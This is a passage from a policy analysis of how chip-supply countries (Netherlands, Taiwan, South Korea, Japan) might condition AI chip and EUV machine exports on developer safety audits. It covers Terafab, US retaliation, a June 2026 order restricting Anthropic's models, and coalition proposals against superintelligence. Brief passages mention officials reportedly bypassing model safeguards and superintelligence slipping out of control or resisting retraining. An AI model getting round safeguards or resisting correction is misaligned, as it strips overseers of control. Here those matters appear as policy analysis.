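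Article 22 may also give Taiwan a new way to impose safety conditions, because officials can attach terms when they approve a foreign investment. In October 2026, TSMC was discussing a role in Musk's Terafab, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it joined, while Musk said TSMC could only sublease part of the site. If they agree, Taiwan could in principle make its approval conditional on Musk's AI company reporting its safety tests. The government would have to justify the condition on grounds such as national security or economic development, and it would be holding up a project that Trump wants.

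### Loss of the shield or stronger ties

Many Taiwanese worry that TSMC is giving away the island's protection by building fabs abroad. Pham and Scholten partly share this concern, since they expect Americans to become less willing to defend Taiwan's fabs once the United States can make enough chips at home. Ramaswamy's statement shows that at least one American politician has reasoned this way. But Pham and Scholten think a TSMC plant in Arizona spreads risk without breaking the links between allies, as long as the United States doesn't try to reproduce the whole supply chain.

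Supporters of the move think it gives Americans more reason to care about Taiwan. Thousands of people in Arizona work for TSMC, and its American customers depend on engineers and research in Taiwan. Taiwan is also raising $4 billion for a Texas industrial park for smaller suppliers (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*). Lutnick has argued that the United States would be poorly placed to protect Taiwan if a war cut off the chips it needed to fight. Pottinger also wants TSMC to spread out its production so that China can put less pressure on the company.

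The outcome probably depends on how much chip production moves to the United States. If American fabs met half of domestic demand, a war over Taiwan would still threaten the other half, and the United States would keep a strong economic interest in preventing it. That interest would be much weaker if American fabs could meet nearly all domestic demand and package the chips themselves, which goes beyond TSMC's current plans.

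### The cost of a threat over AI safety

A Taiwanese threat to American AI developers would damage the second version of the silicon shield more than the first. China's need for chips would stay the same, but Americans would learn that Taiwan itself might cut off their supply. Washington could respond with higher tariffs or larger subsidies to bring production home sooner. It could also delay weapons, such as those in the $11 billion package it approved in December 2025. Beijing might see an open quarrel as a sign that the United States would stay out of a war.

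Even a small increase in the risk of war would be expensive for Taiwan. Its economy produces roughly $900 billion a year, so a war that cut output by 40% would cost about $360 billion in the first year. If a threat raised the yearly chance of such a war by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about $3.6 billion a year, not counting deaths or the loss of self-government. American officials can make a similar estimate, so they may not believe Taiwan would carry out the threat.

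A mild condition might not raise the risk. Taiwan already asks exporters to declare who will use sensitive goods, and in October 2026 it was planning to add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list. The government could use export licences for these goods to ask large buyers for basic safety information without publicly threatening anyone. But Taiwan planned the new controls to bring its rules on sales to China closer to American ones, and it would lose some of the resulting goodwill if it used them against American companies.

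Waiting would also reduce Taiwan's leverage. Domestic production meets less than 2% of American demand, so a Taiwanese embargo would stop most of the supply, and replacing TSMC's factories would take years. Once American fabs can make and package half of the chips the country needs, an embargo would do much less damage. Taiwan therefore has the most leverage now, but it also has the most to lose now by driving production away.

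### South Korea and the Netherlands

South Korea and the Netherlands also depend on American protection, but they have firmer promises than Taiwan.

| Holder | American commitment | US forces in the country | Other treaty allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Law on arms sales, no duty to fight | A small number of trainers | None |
| South Korea | Mutual defence treaty of 1953 | About 28,500 troops | None |
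| Netherlands | NATO treaty of 1949 | A small contingent | 30 other NATO members |

South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, and only the United States has promised to defend it. An American president could pressure it by threatening to withdraw troops or by charging more for their presence. American policymakers have considered using this dependence to influence chip exports. Pottinger notes that Taiwan and South Korea rely heavily on the United States for defence, and recommends that Washington align them with the aims of its foreign direct product rule.

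The Netherlands is safer than Taiwan because it doesn't border a hostile power and has other allies, including nuclear-armed Britain and France. A US law passed in December 2023 also bars the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. But a president could still withdraw troops from Europe or reduce support for Ukraine.

A Taiwanese chip embargo would affect AI developers soonest, but Taiwan depends most on American goodwill, which makes American pressure hard for it to withstand. The Netherlands could take a larger risk with its security, but withholding new EUV machines would take far longer to affect developers.

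## Conditions on supply to American AI developers

Companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands rarely sell directly to American AI developers, and chips pass through several other companies before a developer uses them. Officials who want to put a condition on one developer therefore have to find a point on that route where they can identify and stop that developer's chips.

### From a machine or wafer to a developer

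A developer may rent Nvidia processors from a cloud company. TSMC uses EUV machines from ASML to print wafers for Nvidia and many other customers. It packages Nvidia's processors with Korean HBM, and an assembler builds them into servers. The cloud company buys the servers and rents them out, often to several tenants, and TSMC does not need to know who they are.

| Link in the route | Who could impose a condition | Could it single out one developer? | Who else would lose supply? |
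|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine sent to TSMC | Netherlands | No | All customers for TSMC's advanced chips |
| HBM sent for packaging | South Korea | Rarely | Most buyers of AI processors |
| Nvidia processor leaving Taiwan | Taiwan | Only if Nvidia names the final user | Nvidia's other customers, if it doesn't |
| Processor designed for one company | Taiwan | Yes, if that company is the developer | Anyone renting from that company |
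| Server sent to a cloud company | Taiwan, if it ships from there | It could name the cloud company but not easily its tenant | The other tenants |
| Rental of computing power | United States | Yes | Nobody |

Conditions become more precise further down the supply chain, but those who control semiconductor supply have less power at that stage. The contract to rent computing power names the developer, but it is usually between two American companies and covers a data centre in the United States.

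Cutting supply early in the supply chain to enforce a condition on one developer would mostly affect other users. If the developer uses a share s of the world's AI compute, a cut that reduces all users' supply by the same proportion takes (1 − s)/s times as much compute from the others as from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% at the end of 2025. If one of them uses 8%, other users lose 11.5 chips for every chip it loses. The developer may lose less than its share, because it can outbid smaller customers.

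Some campaigners would accept that waste because they want to slow every developer. AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race* summarises a commentary that calls for an EU ban on exports of ASML's machines to force a pause in AI development. AInauten objects that a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States. A general ban avoids the problem of identifying developers, but it gives a careful developer no way to keep its supply.

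Taiwan could target developers more precisely with processors that a company designs for its own use. Google's AI processors, for example, go mainly to Google and a few large partners. Suppliers already choose between such customers for commercial reasons. iXBT's *Илон Маск может купить 100 передовых литографов ASML для своего мегазавода Terafab* (2026) cites Taiwanese media reports that Global Unichip, which handles Tesla's chip production at TSMC, is giving scarce capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google. Tesla's next processor may be late as a result. A government could in principle favour developers with good safety practices in the same way, if it had the legal power to interfere in TSMC's orders.

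However, conditions that name only the buyer can miss the company that uses the chips. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre and then rented all of it to Anthropic, so safety terms attached to xAI's purchase would not have bound Anthropic unless they also covered tenants.

### The proposal in *De Volkskrant*

Maheshwari and Barten's proposal avoids most of this route because it focuses on a buyer that also develops AI. According to van Gerven, they want far broader restrictions on ASML's exports than the Netherlands has now, and want to reserve the best machines for law-abiding buyers whose AI work is peaceful, safe, sustainable and under democratic control.

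Taken literally, these criteria would hardly affect ASML's existing customers. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject* names TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel as the main ones. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, but their factories supply the companies that are. If the Dutch government judged only the buyer's own AI work, OpenAI and Anthropic could continue as before. If it also judged the work of the buyer's customers, it would need a long chain of contracts to enforce its decision.

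Meeting the criteria might also bring an American developer into conflict with its own government. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, according to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. A developer that promised the Netherlands to keep its AI "peaceful" could face similar treatment, which would add to the cost C that it weighs before accepting the condition.

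Van Gerven's reply that only international agreements can meaningfully restrain AI is strongest when a condition applies to a single buyer. If Musk's companies slowed down to satisfy the Dutch government, rivals that had made no promises could take their customers and staff. A treaty between the United States and China could bind all the leading developers at once.

But "only" is too strong, because California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI without waiting for a treaty, and several developers have accepted outside scrutiny. These measures are weaker than an international ceiling on training, but a Dutch condition on supply could reinforce them while governments negotiate one.

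### Why Terafab is easier to reach

Terafab would put most of the steps between the chipmaking machines and the AI developer under one owner. Musk plans to make processors and memory and package them at the same site in Texas, for his own companies. The Dutch government could therefore name the chipmaker and the AI developer in the same licence. It would not need cooperation from Nvidia or a cloud company, and few other customers would lose their chips if the developer broke its promises.

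Musk has said that he depends on ASML. In June 2026 he told its employees by video that Terafab could not exist without EUV machines, according to 世界新聞網's *馬斯克為Terafab搶EUV機台鋪路 「現身」ASML技術大會大談半導體計畫*. Terafab also needs machines from the American equipment makers and Tokyo Electron, and was in talks with about ten South Korean suppliers, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) reported in October.

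The project has become much larger since Maheshwari and Barten wrote. Terafab's managers told ASML in the summer that they might need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*, which cites The Information. The article's estimate of about $40 billion for the order assumes $400 million per machine, which is closer to the price of ASML's newest type of EUV machine than to the roughly €240 million ASML has been earning per EUV machine. Terafab's process uses both the newest type and the older one, so the real total could be much lower.

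An order of that size would average 25 machines a year. In *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, Jacobs (2026) expects ASML's capacity to rise to at least 80 a year, so Terafab might take up to about 30% of that capacity. At €240 million each and a 56% margin, 25 machines would bring ASML about €3.4 billion in gross profit. If ASML refused the order and resold four of every five machines, it would lose about €0.7 billion a year, compared with €0.13 billion in the earlier example, in which it resold five of six.

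How easily ASML could find other buyers depends partly on how much it has planned for Terafab's demand. Finance chief Roger Dassen said in July that ASML's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 took account of Terafab, according to iXBT's *ASML уже подстраивает свои мощности под Terafab* (2026). The December report says ASML's internal forecasts had included little of this demand because people there thought Musk's plans were too ambitious. If the December report is right, other customers would probably take most of the machines that Terafab couldn't have. If ASML has built new capacity for Terafab, it might have more trouble finding buyers in 2029 and 2030.

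The threat to Terafab, however, would have little effect on Musk's AI development in the next two years. He said in October that his companies would have up to 3 gigawatts of AI computing capacity running by the end of 2026 and expected 13 gigawatts a year later. They plan to start using a cluster of 440,000 new Nvidia processors by mid-2027. Terafab would supply none of that capacity. Musk hopes for volume production there in the second half of 2028, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it by mid-2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026).

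Musk would still have a lot of money at stake. Terafab has budgeted $16.8 billion for its Texas site, and the more it spends before the machines arrive, the more damaging a Dutch refusal would be. A condition that also covered service would keep some leverage after delivery. But Musk could move his orders to another factory. Terafab and Tesla are considering having Intel make Tesla's chips if Terafab is late, so a refusal might just shift the work to Intel's existing EUV machines.

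The Dutch government would then have to extend the condition to Intel or let Musk avoid it. Extending it would be a much more serious step, because the US government owns about 10% of Intel and Intel makes chips for many companies unconnected to Musk.

A rule that covers only developers with their own factories would also give other developers a reason not to build any. Google could keep using TSMC and avoid the condition. The Netherlands would gain influence over one developer but encourage the others to keep using outside manufacturers, where its licences have less effect on them.

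### How Washington could retaliate

The table lists four American responses, with the likeliest first.

| Response | How soon it would hurt | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on Dutch or European goods | Weeks to months | Higher prices for American buyers |
| Withholding parts or software from ASML | Weeks to months | Fewer machines for American and allied fabs |
| Cutting off access to American AI models | Days | Lost sales for American developers |
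| Weakening security guarantees | Hard to predict | A weaker NATO |

A president would probably turn to tariffs first because he can impose them without damaging the chip supply he wants to protect. The United States can also target individual EU countries. In 2019, during the Airbus subsidy dispute, it put a 25% tariff on French wine but not on Italian wine. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, over Greenland, but dropped the threat within days. A Dutch threat against an American factory would give him a more direct grievance. He would probably exempt ASML's machines, since taxing them would raise costs for Intel and Micron.

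Withholding parts would put more pressure on ASML but would also slow American chipmaking, because ASML makes some of its light sources in San Diego. The United States might prefer to restrict software or business services used by other Dutch organisations. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after Washington imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself. Cutting off thousands of Dutch companies, rather than one official, would push European customers towards other suppliers.

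A loss of AI access has become more plausible since June 2026 and could easily swap places with withheld parts in this ranking. Weaker security guarantees come last because weakening them over a commercial dispute would endanger other allies and American forces. A president could still hint that the Netherlands had become a less valued ally, and Dutch ministers would have to consider that possibility before any American official mentioned it.

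Musk might also retaliate by restricting Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in Ukraine. Ukraine's army relies heavily on it, and the Dutch government supports Ukraine's defence. Musk would lose revenue and political goodwill too, but the Netherlands has no comparable substitute to offer.

### The June 2026 order against foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released that week. Foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, also lost access. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company switched the models off for everyone. It presumably did so because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans.

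According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, the Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic believed the government was worried about people using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. The company said the evidence it had seen was verbal and concerned a narrow method, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

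The cut-off shocked American allies because Anthropic had just begun sharing Mythos more widely. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), the company had extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks earlier. The administration also restricted OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, but later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

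The United States can withdraw AI access much faster than the Netherlands can affect American computing power. If both governments carried out their threats on the same day, Dutch users could lose the best models within days, while a refusal of new EUV machines would take about a year to reduce the amount of working compute. Dutch hospitals, banks and engineering firms that had built their work around those models would come under pressure long before the American developer did.

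The June order applied to allies and adversaries alike, and officials justified it by the danger of misuse, so it wasn't retaliation. It shows that Washington can cut off foreign users, but it is little evidence that Washington would do so to punish one ally. Anthropic complained that the order disrupted a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people. A narrower order against Dutch companies would hurt American developers less, but it would give every other foreign customer a reason not to rely on them.

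Some European users could switch to the French developer Mistral, although it too relies on Nvidia's processors. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder after investing €1.3 billion, in a partnership meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine* (2026). Others could use models that anyone can download. Neither option would fully replace the best American systems, especially for finding software weaknesses before attackers do.

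The order made a commercial AI product depend on security, so Washington could hardly object to safety conditions by arguing that governments should never do this. It could still argue that the decision was one for the American government, which has far better access to the developers and their models.

### What the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument could add

The EU has a law for cases in which another country uses trade or investment to force a policy change. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, also protects individual member states. If the United States imposed tariffs to make the Netherlands withdraw a safety condition, the law could apply. The process has three main stages:

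1. The European Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
2. EU governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether the measure counts as coercion. This requires 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can block it.
3. If talks fail, the Commission can prepare countermeasures, which may take up to another six months.

The EU could raise tariffs in return, restrict American companies' access to public contracts, or limit trade in services. Limits on services might matter most because American cloud and AI companies earn a lot in Europe. But the full procedure could take about a year, and the June order cut off users immediately. The instrument would be more useful if the EU prepared its response before the Netherlands imposed the condition.

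EU governments might also disagree about whether the Netherlands deserved help. Germany and Ireland would risk American retaliation for a Dutch decision, and the Commission would be reluctant to defend a condition that went beyond EU export law. The condition's purpose would also matter, because if ministers used ASML's machines to make Washington sign an AI treaty, the Netherlands would itself be using trade to change another government's policy. A narrow condition on one buyer's safety practices would be easier to present as ordinary export control.

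The Netherlands might respond outside the EU procedure. In *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future*, Ghori thinks a subtle signal that the Dutch might break ranks on China could have a great effect. Washington would notice, but it might respond by taking over more of ASML's licensing. Selling better machines to China would also probably not make AI development safer unless China accepted the same conditions.

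### Whether holders would choose safety or access

Most advice on this kind of leverage recommends using it for something other than safety. Winter-Levy and his co-authors want middle powers to secure continued access to AI. The best strategy, in their view, depends on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between those models and cheap or openly available ones. They combine the two into four scenarios:

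| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, a few American companies develop systems that others can't easily copy, and the US government has good reason to keep the best ones at home. Winter-Levy and his colleagues see the June restrictions as an early sign of this. They suggest that some middle powers should find a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. They think such leverage is valuable in almost every scenario, especially where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

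A safety condition would also have the most effect in Chokepoint World, because only a few developers would matter and they would need huge numbers of chips. But losing access would hurt the holder most in that scenario. If the premium were small, the Netherlands could risk its access more easily, but a condition on American developers would leave out many others with models nearly as good.

Other writers also put economic or strategic interests first. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that middle powers should help the United States beat China and, in return, secure continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, wants countries to use bottlenecks to share in AI-driven growth and gain bargaining power. Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, recommends specialising in one part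 of the supply chain and gives ASML as the leading example.

The Dutch debate about Terafab has produced similar demands. ManagementSite's *Musk at the Gate* asks whether the project would strengthen Dutch suppliers, develop local talent or bring investment in European chip production. It warns against becoming the "machine room" of someone else's AI empire but doesn't ask Musk to test his models.

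Access is also an easier demand to win because American developers want it too. Anthropic objected to the June order and earns money from foreign customers, so its interests would partly match those of a Dutch government that demanded access. If the Dutch demanded costly safety measures instead, Anthropic would become an opponent. The Dutch could demand both, but each additional demand raises C and makes a refusal more likely.

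The Netherlands could serve both purposes by demanding that American developers let a European public testing institute examine new models before release. Dutch officials would gain early access for defence against cyberattacks, and the institute might find dangers that the developer had missed. The institute's access would still depend on the US government, which could stop it with another order like the one in June.

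### Terms that developers have already accepted

A supply condition would be most likely to succeed if it added little to what developers had already promised or the law already required. Several developers had made suitable promises by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

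A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws rely heavily on the developers' own reports, so evaluators or auditors would be a useful check.

The Netherlands could build on these commitments in a licence for Terafab:

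> ASML may deliver and service EUV machines for Terafab if, once a year, each affiliated company that trains frontier AI models on any chips provides:
>
> 1. a statement from an independent auditor that the auditor had the access the company promised;
> 2. a list of serious safety incidents the company has reported under American state law;
> 3. a short explanation of any audit finding the company has not corrected.

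The phrase "on any chips" matters because Musk's companies will train their models on Nvidia processors for years before Terafab makes many chips. Dutch officials would only have to check that the audit had taken place, not judge whether a model was safe or send inspectors to Texas. The auditor could be American, which would make it harder for Washington to object on security grounds.

Such a condition would cost Musk little compared with a delay. Suppose the audit costs $20 million a year, and losing the machines would tie up Terafab's $16.8 billion budget for a year. At an 8% annual cost of capital, that delay would cost about $1.3 billion, so Terafab should accept the audit if refusing raises its chance of losing the machines by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Musk might still refuse for fear that later Dutch governments would ask for more.

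The mild terms would improve safety less than a strict condition, because xAI has already signed the accord. Their main benefit would be making that promise harder to abandon. A licence that cut the chance of xAI dropping its auditor within three years from, say, 20% to 5% may be worth having if the threat has few drawbacks for the Netherlands and the auditor is competent. It would be worth little if xAI could choose an auditor that never found anything wrong.

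Developers might also promise less if the Netherlands turned every voluntary commitment into a licence condition. Dutch ministers could reduce this risk by using only terms that several developers had accepted and by fixing them for the life of the licence. The US government might still dislike a foreign government enforcing an American accord, but it would find it hard to attack terms it had endorsed.

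The same terms would be harder to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on long chains of suppliers. Taiwan could ask for an auditor's statement when it licensed a large shipment of AI servers, but the cloud company buying the servers might not yet know which developer would use them. Nvidia's signature on the accord would help a little, because the company has already endorsed the external audits it would be asking its customers to accept.

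A holder could also offer a reward instead of threatening a refusal. Musk thanked ASML in October for speeding up Terafab's deliveries, so he clearly values faster delivery. The Dutch government could promise quick licence decisions to buyers with an outside audit and follow the normal procedure for everyone else. A buyer that declined the audit would wait longer but keep its supply, so Washington would have less reason to retaliate. The reward would be modest, because the government controls only how quickly it issues the licence, while ASML decides who gets its machines first.

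## Joint action by several supplier countries

If only the Netherlands required Terafab to accept an annual safety audit, it would face American retaliation by itself. If Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also made the audit a condition of their export licences, the United States would have to press four governments to drop it. A coalition could therefore make a supply condition stronger and safer to impose, provided its members stayed together.

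### What a coalition adds to one country's threat

A coalition increases the damage D from a cut-off by removing substitutes, which matters most where two holders compete. Samsung could take some of TSMC's orders if Taiwan withheld chips and South Korea didn't, and Canon and Nikon could replace some of the older lithography machines that ASML refused to sell. Canada lost its reactor sale to Argentina in much the same way, because West Germany asked for weaker safeguards.

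Most supplier countries, however, don't compete with each other, because they sell different products. A chipmaker needs both Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist, and an AI processor also needs Korean memory. If Japan left a coalition, its photoresist would not replace the Dutch machines that were still being withheld. In an oil cartel, by contrast, every member sells the same product, so a member that defects can supply the others' customers.

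A coalition could also share the cost of retaliation. Suppose American retaliation cost the Dutch economy €5 billion, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan divided the loss in proportion to their GDP. The Dutch would bear about €0.5 billion and the Germans about €1.9 billion. But no fund exists to do this. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument could help the Netherlands impose countermeasures, but Germany would not automatically share Dutch losses.

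A rule that several governments apply to every developer also looks more legitimate than a Dutch rule applied only to one American billionaire. Joint action might give South Korea the legal power it probably lacks on its own.

### Which countries could block production

The table gives rough judgements of what each combination could do if it had the legal power and the will, based on the market shares and delays described earlier. The last column covers whether the United States could get around the block within several years by expanding production elsewhere.

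| Members | Would most new AI processors stop within a year? | Would the block last? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, alone or with Germany | No, unless ASML also ended service | Yes |
| Taiwan alone | Yes | No, other foundries could expand with ASML's machines |
| South Korea alone | Probably | No, Micron could expand |
| Japan alone | Probably, once photoresist stocks ran out | Uncertain |
| Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | Uncertain |
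| Netherlands and Taiwan | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands with Japan or South Korea | Probably | Yes |

Taiwan, South Korea and probably Japan could each stop production quickly on their own, so no single country is needed in every combination that could do so. Any combination that could clearly make a stoppage last would need the Netherlands, because replacement factories would need Dutch EUV machines. Germany adds little physical control, because EU law gives it few ways to stop Zeiss and Trumpf from supplying a Dutch factory. Its main contribution would be its economy, the largest of the five.

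Two members could therefore be enough to stop production. Adding more would help mainly by spreading the retaliation among more countries, but it would also give Washington more governments to pressure.

### Why members might give way

A member has a reason to stay only if leaving would cost it more than it would save. Let G be the value it places on what its continued participation achieves, S the compensation it gets from the others, and P the penalty for leaving. L is the trade it loses by staying and R the retaliation it suffers. It stays when

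G + S + P > L + R

The United States could concentrate its retaliation, raising R for the most exposed member and offering that country an exemption if it leaves. The others would then have to raise S quickly, and voters in Germany or Japan might not want to pay for a Dutch licensing decision.

The members also fear different things. Taiwan worries about weapons deliveries, South Korea about American troops, and Germany about tariffs on its cars. Japan relies on an American security treaty and has already lost some of its rare earth supply to Chinese pressure. A package that protected the Netherlands from tariffs would do nothing for Taiwan's defence.

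Joint decisions would be slower than one country's. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took more than 15 years to adopt a rule that Canada had applied alone. Supplier countries could save time by agreeing in advance how to respond to each type of breach, although a government might still refuse to act after a breach.

None of the other four governments formally recognises Taiwan as a state, which makes a joint treaty diplomatically difficult. Including Taiwan would anger Beijing, and leaving it out would lose the member whose threat to cut off supply would take effect fastest. Each government could instead put the same condition into its own licences, but nothing would then stop any of them from quietly dropping it.

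### The ASI Prevention draft

The most ambitious plan for a coalition appeared in 2025 on the ASI Prevention website. This draft agreement would unite middle powers to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). The MIRI draft, by contrast, centres on a coalition led by the two superpowers, as Scher and colleagues explain.

The drafters start from the premise that middle powers can't realistically win an AI race or order the superpowers to stop. These countries might instead make the "Vassal's Wager", the drafters' term for allying with a superpower and hoping it still respects their sovereignty once nobody can resist it. The wager also depends on the superpower keeping its own AI under control. The drafters conclude that most middle powers would do better to stop the race together.

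Members would accept a system for verifying that nobody was building ASI. The drafters don't design this system themselves and suggest borrowing one, such as the relevant articles of the MIRI draft. Their own contribution is a way to pressure other countries into joining:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country outside the system crosses an agreed red line in AI research, all members impose the matching penalty at the same time.
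3. As the research becomes more dangerous, the penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Under the first step, a country that wants the coalition's chips and machines has to accept verification. The drafters cite the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents. With fixed penalties, outsiders should know what to expect, and joint action should spread any retaliation across the members.

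The import restrictions would hurt members. Dutch companies would have to stop using American AI models, the same loss the US government could inflict by cutting them off. The Netherlands would no longer have to fear that threat, but it would suffer the loss as soon as the restrictions began.

The drafters justify such harsh measures by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely because each can destroy the other. But the drafters argue that a country that automated all the important steps of AI research would pull further ahead and eventually become impossible to resist. The case for the later penalties depends largely on this claim, because if rivals could catch up by copying methods or stealing model weights, the world would have more time and less reason to risk economic isolation or war.

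The self-defence clause is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs. Many governments accept that this covers an imminent attack, but training an AI model is far from what that usually means. A new definition agreed among members couldn't change the rights of other countries. None of the five holders has nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres would be hard to believe. The clause might also frighten off the cautious governments that the coalition would need.

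### Whether the thresholds guarantee a chokepoint

The drafters recommend that the agreement take effect once its signatories have at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, countries can declare their support without imposing sanctions or provoking a superpower while the group is still weak. But neither threshold measures control over chips. The table uses approximate GDP figures for 2025 at market exchange rates.

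| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Would the agreement take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 11% | 4% | No |
| Those five plus India, Britain and France | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Mexico and Australia | 21% | 26% | Yes |

The thresholds therefore don't guarantee that any of the five holders is a member. The nine countries in the last row could activate the agreement but could not withhold an EUV machine, TSMC's chips or Korean memory. The five holders together could withhold all of these but would fall far short of both thresholds.

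The population threshold gives India unusual influence, because India has almost 18% of the world's people. Without India, China or the United States, a coalition would need at least nine other countries to reach 20%. The drafters could require some holders to join before the agreement took effect, but each required country could then block it. The nuclear test ban treaty needs 44 named states to ratify it and still hasn't entered into force, three decades after it opened for signature. Requiring the Netherlands and any one of Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would reduce this risk slightly, because only the Netherlands could block the agreement alone.

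### Whether Washington could break up the coalition

A critic of the draft objected that the United States could pressure members separately and make early defection attractive. One of the drafters accepted the point and admitted that the first version hadn't dealt with it. He suggested two remedies: very heavy penalties for members that leave, and a deep conviction among their leaders that ASI endangers them.

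In the earlier inequality, the penalties raise P and the conviction raises G. The second remedy is more convincing, because heavy penalties would discourage countries from joining, and the remaining members would have to impose them on a friend just when the coalition had lost strength. Leaders who believed that even a friendly superpower's ASI would end their country's independence would be harder to buy off, but judging by the Stanford workshop, few governments believe this.

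The same critic also thought that leaders who expected ASI within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The drafter agreed and said this was why the plan needed its more extreme measures. He hoped that economic pressure would at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared stronger deterrence. A complete halt in chip deliveries could plausibly slow them, but withholding only new machines would come too late.

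### Forethought's bargain with the United States

Forethought shares the fear of American dominance but proposes almost the opposite strategy, in which middle powers help the United States beat China. In the first stage, the middle powers would keep as much economic and military power as they could while AI advanced. They would host secure data centres for American developers, invest in the companies and use their models widely, so that the United States would lose more by cutting them off. They would also ask for the same commercial terms as American customers and comparable access for their armed forces.

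Allies would back these requests by threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, in return for Chinese AI, if the United States withheld its best AI. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. The threat would also be hard to carry out, because US rules could block many of the sales. Taiwan could hardly make it, since the sales would strengthen the government that claims its territory.

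Much later, allies might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States took their chips, built superintelligence and then broke its promise of access. But a government confident enough to break that promise would have good reason to disable the switches first.

The second stage is a fallback in case the United States still moves towards global dominance. Middle powers would first ask the United States to pause or slow down. They would also ask that its superintelligence refuse any order to crush other countries, even if Americans tried to retrain or replace the system. Forethought thinks the United States might give up relatively little, because it could still grow much richer than its allies. But to bind their country fully, Americans would have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently. Inspectors would also have to check whether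 any future government could overpower that AI, which is far harder than checking how developers trained it.

| | ASI Prevention draft | Forethought's bargain |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks of the United States | Stop work towards ASI and accept verification | Share frontier AI and build systems that won't crush allies |
| What the United States gets | Trade with members and pressure on China to stop too | Chips and support against China |
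| What happens if it refuses | Rising sanctions, possibly force | Allies supply China instead |
| Main danger for allies | Retaliation before the coalition is strong | Helping a dangerous race in return for promises that may fail |

The choice depends largely on which danger worries a government most. A government that expects developers to lose control of superintelligence has little reason to help one side build it sooner, even in return for guaranteed access. If a government mainly fears American or Chinese domination and thinks the technical problems are manageable, it would have to do much less at the start under Forethought's plan. Forethought also sees a benefit in stronger middle powers putting pressure on reckless developers, but warns that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could speed up the race.

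### Pax Silica

The existing groups are much closer to Forethought's bargain than to the ASI Prevention draft. The most important is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025, and its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

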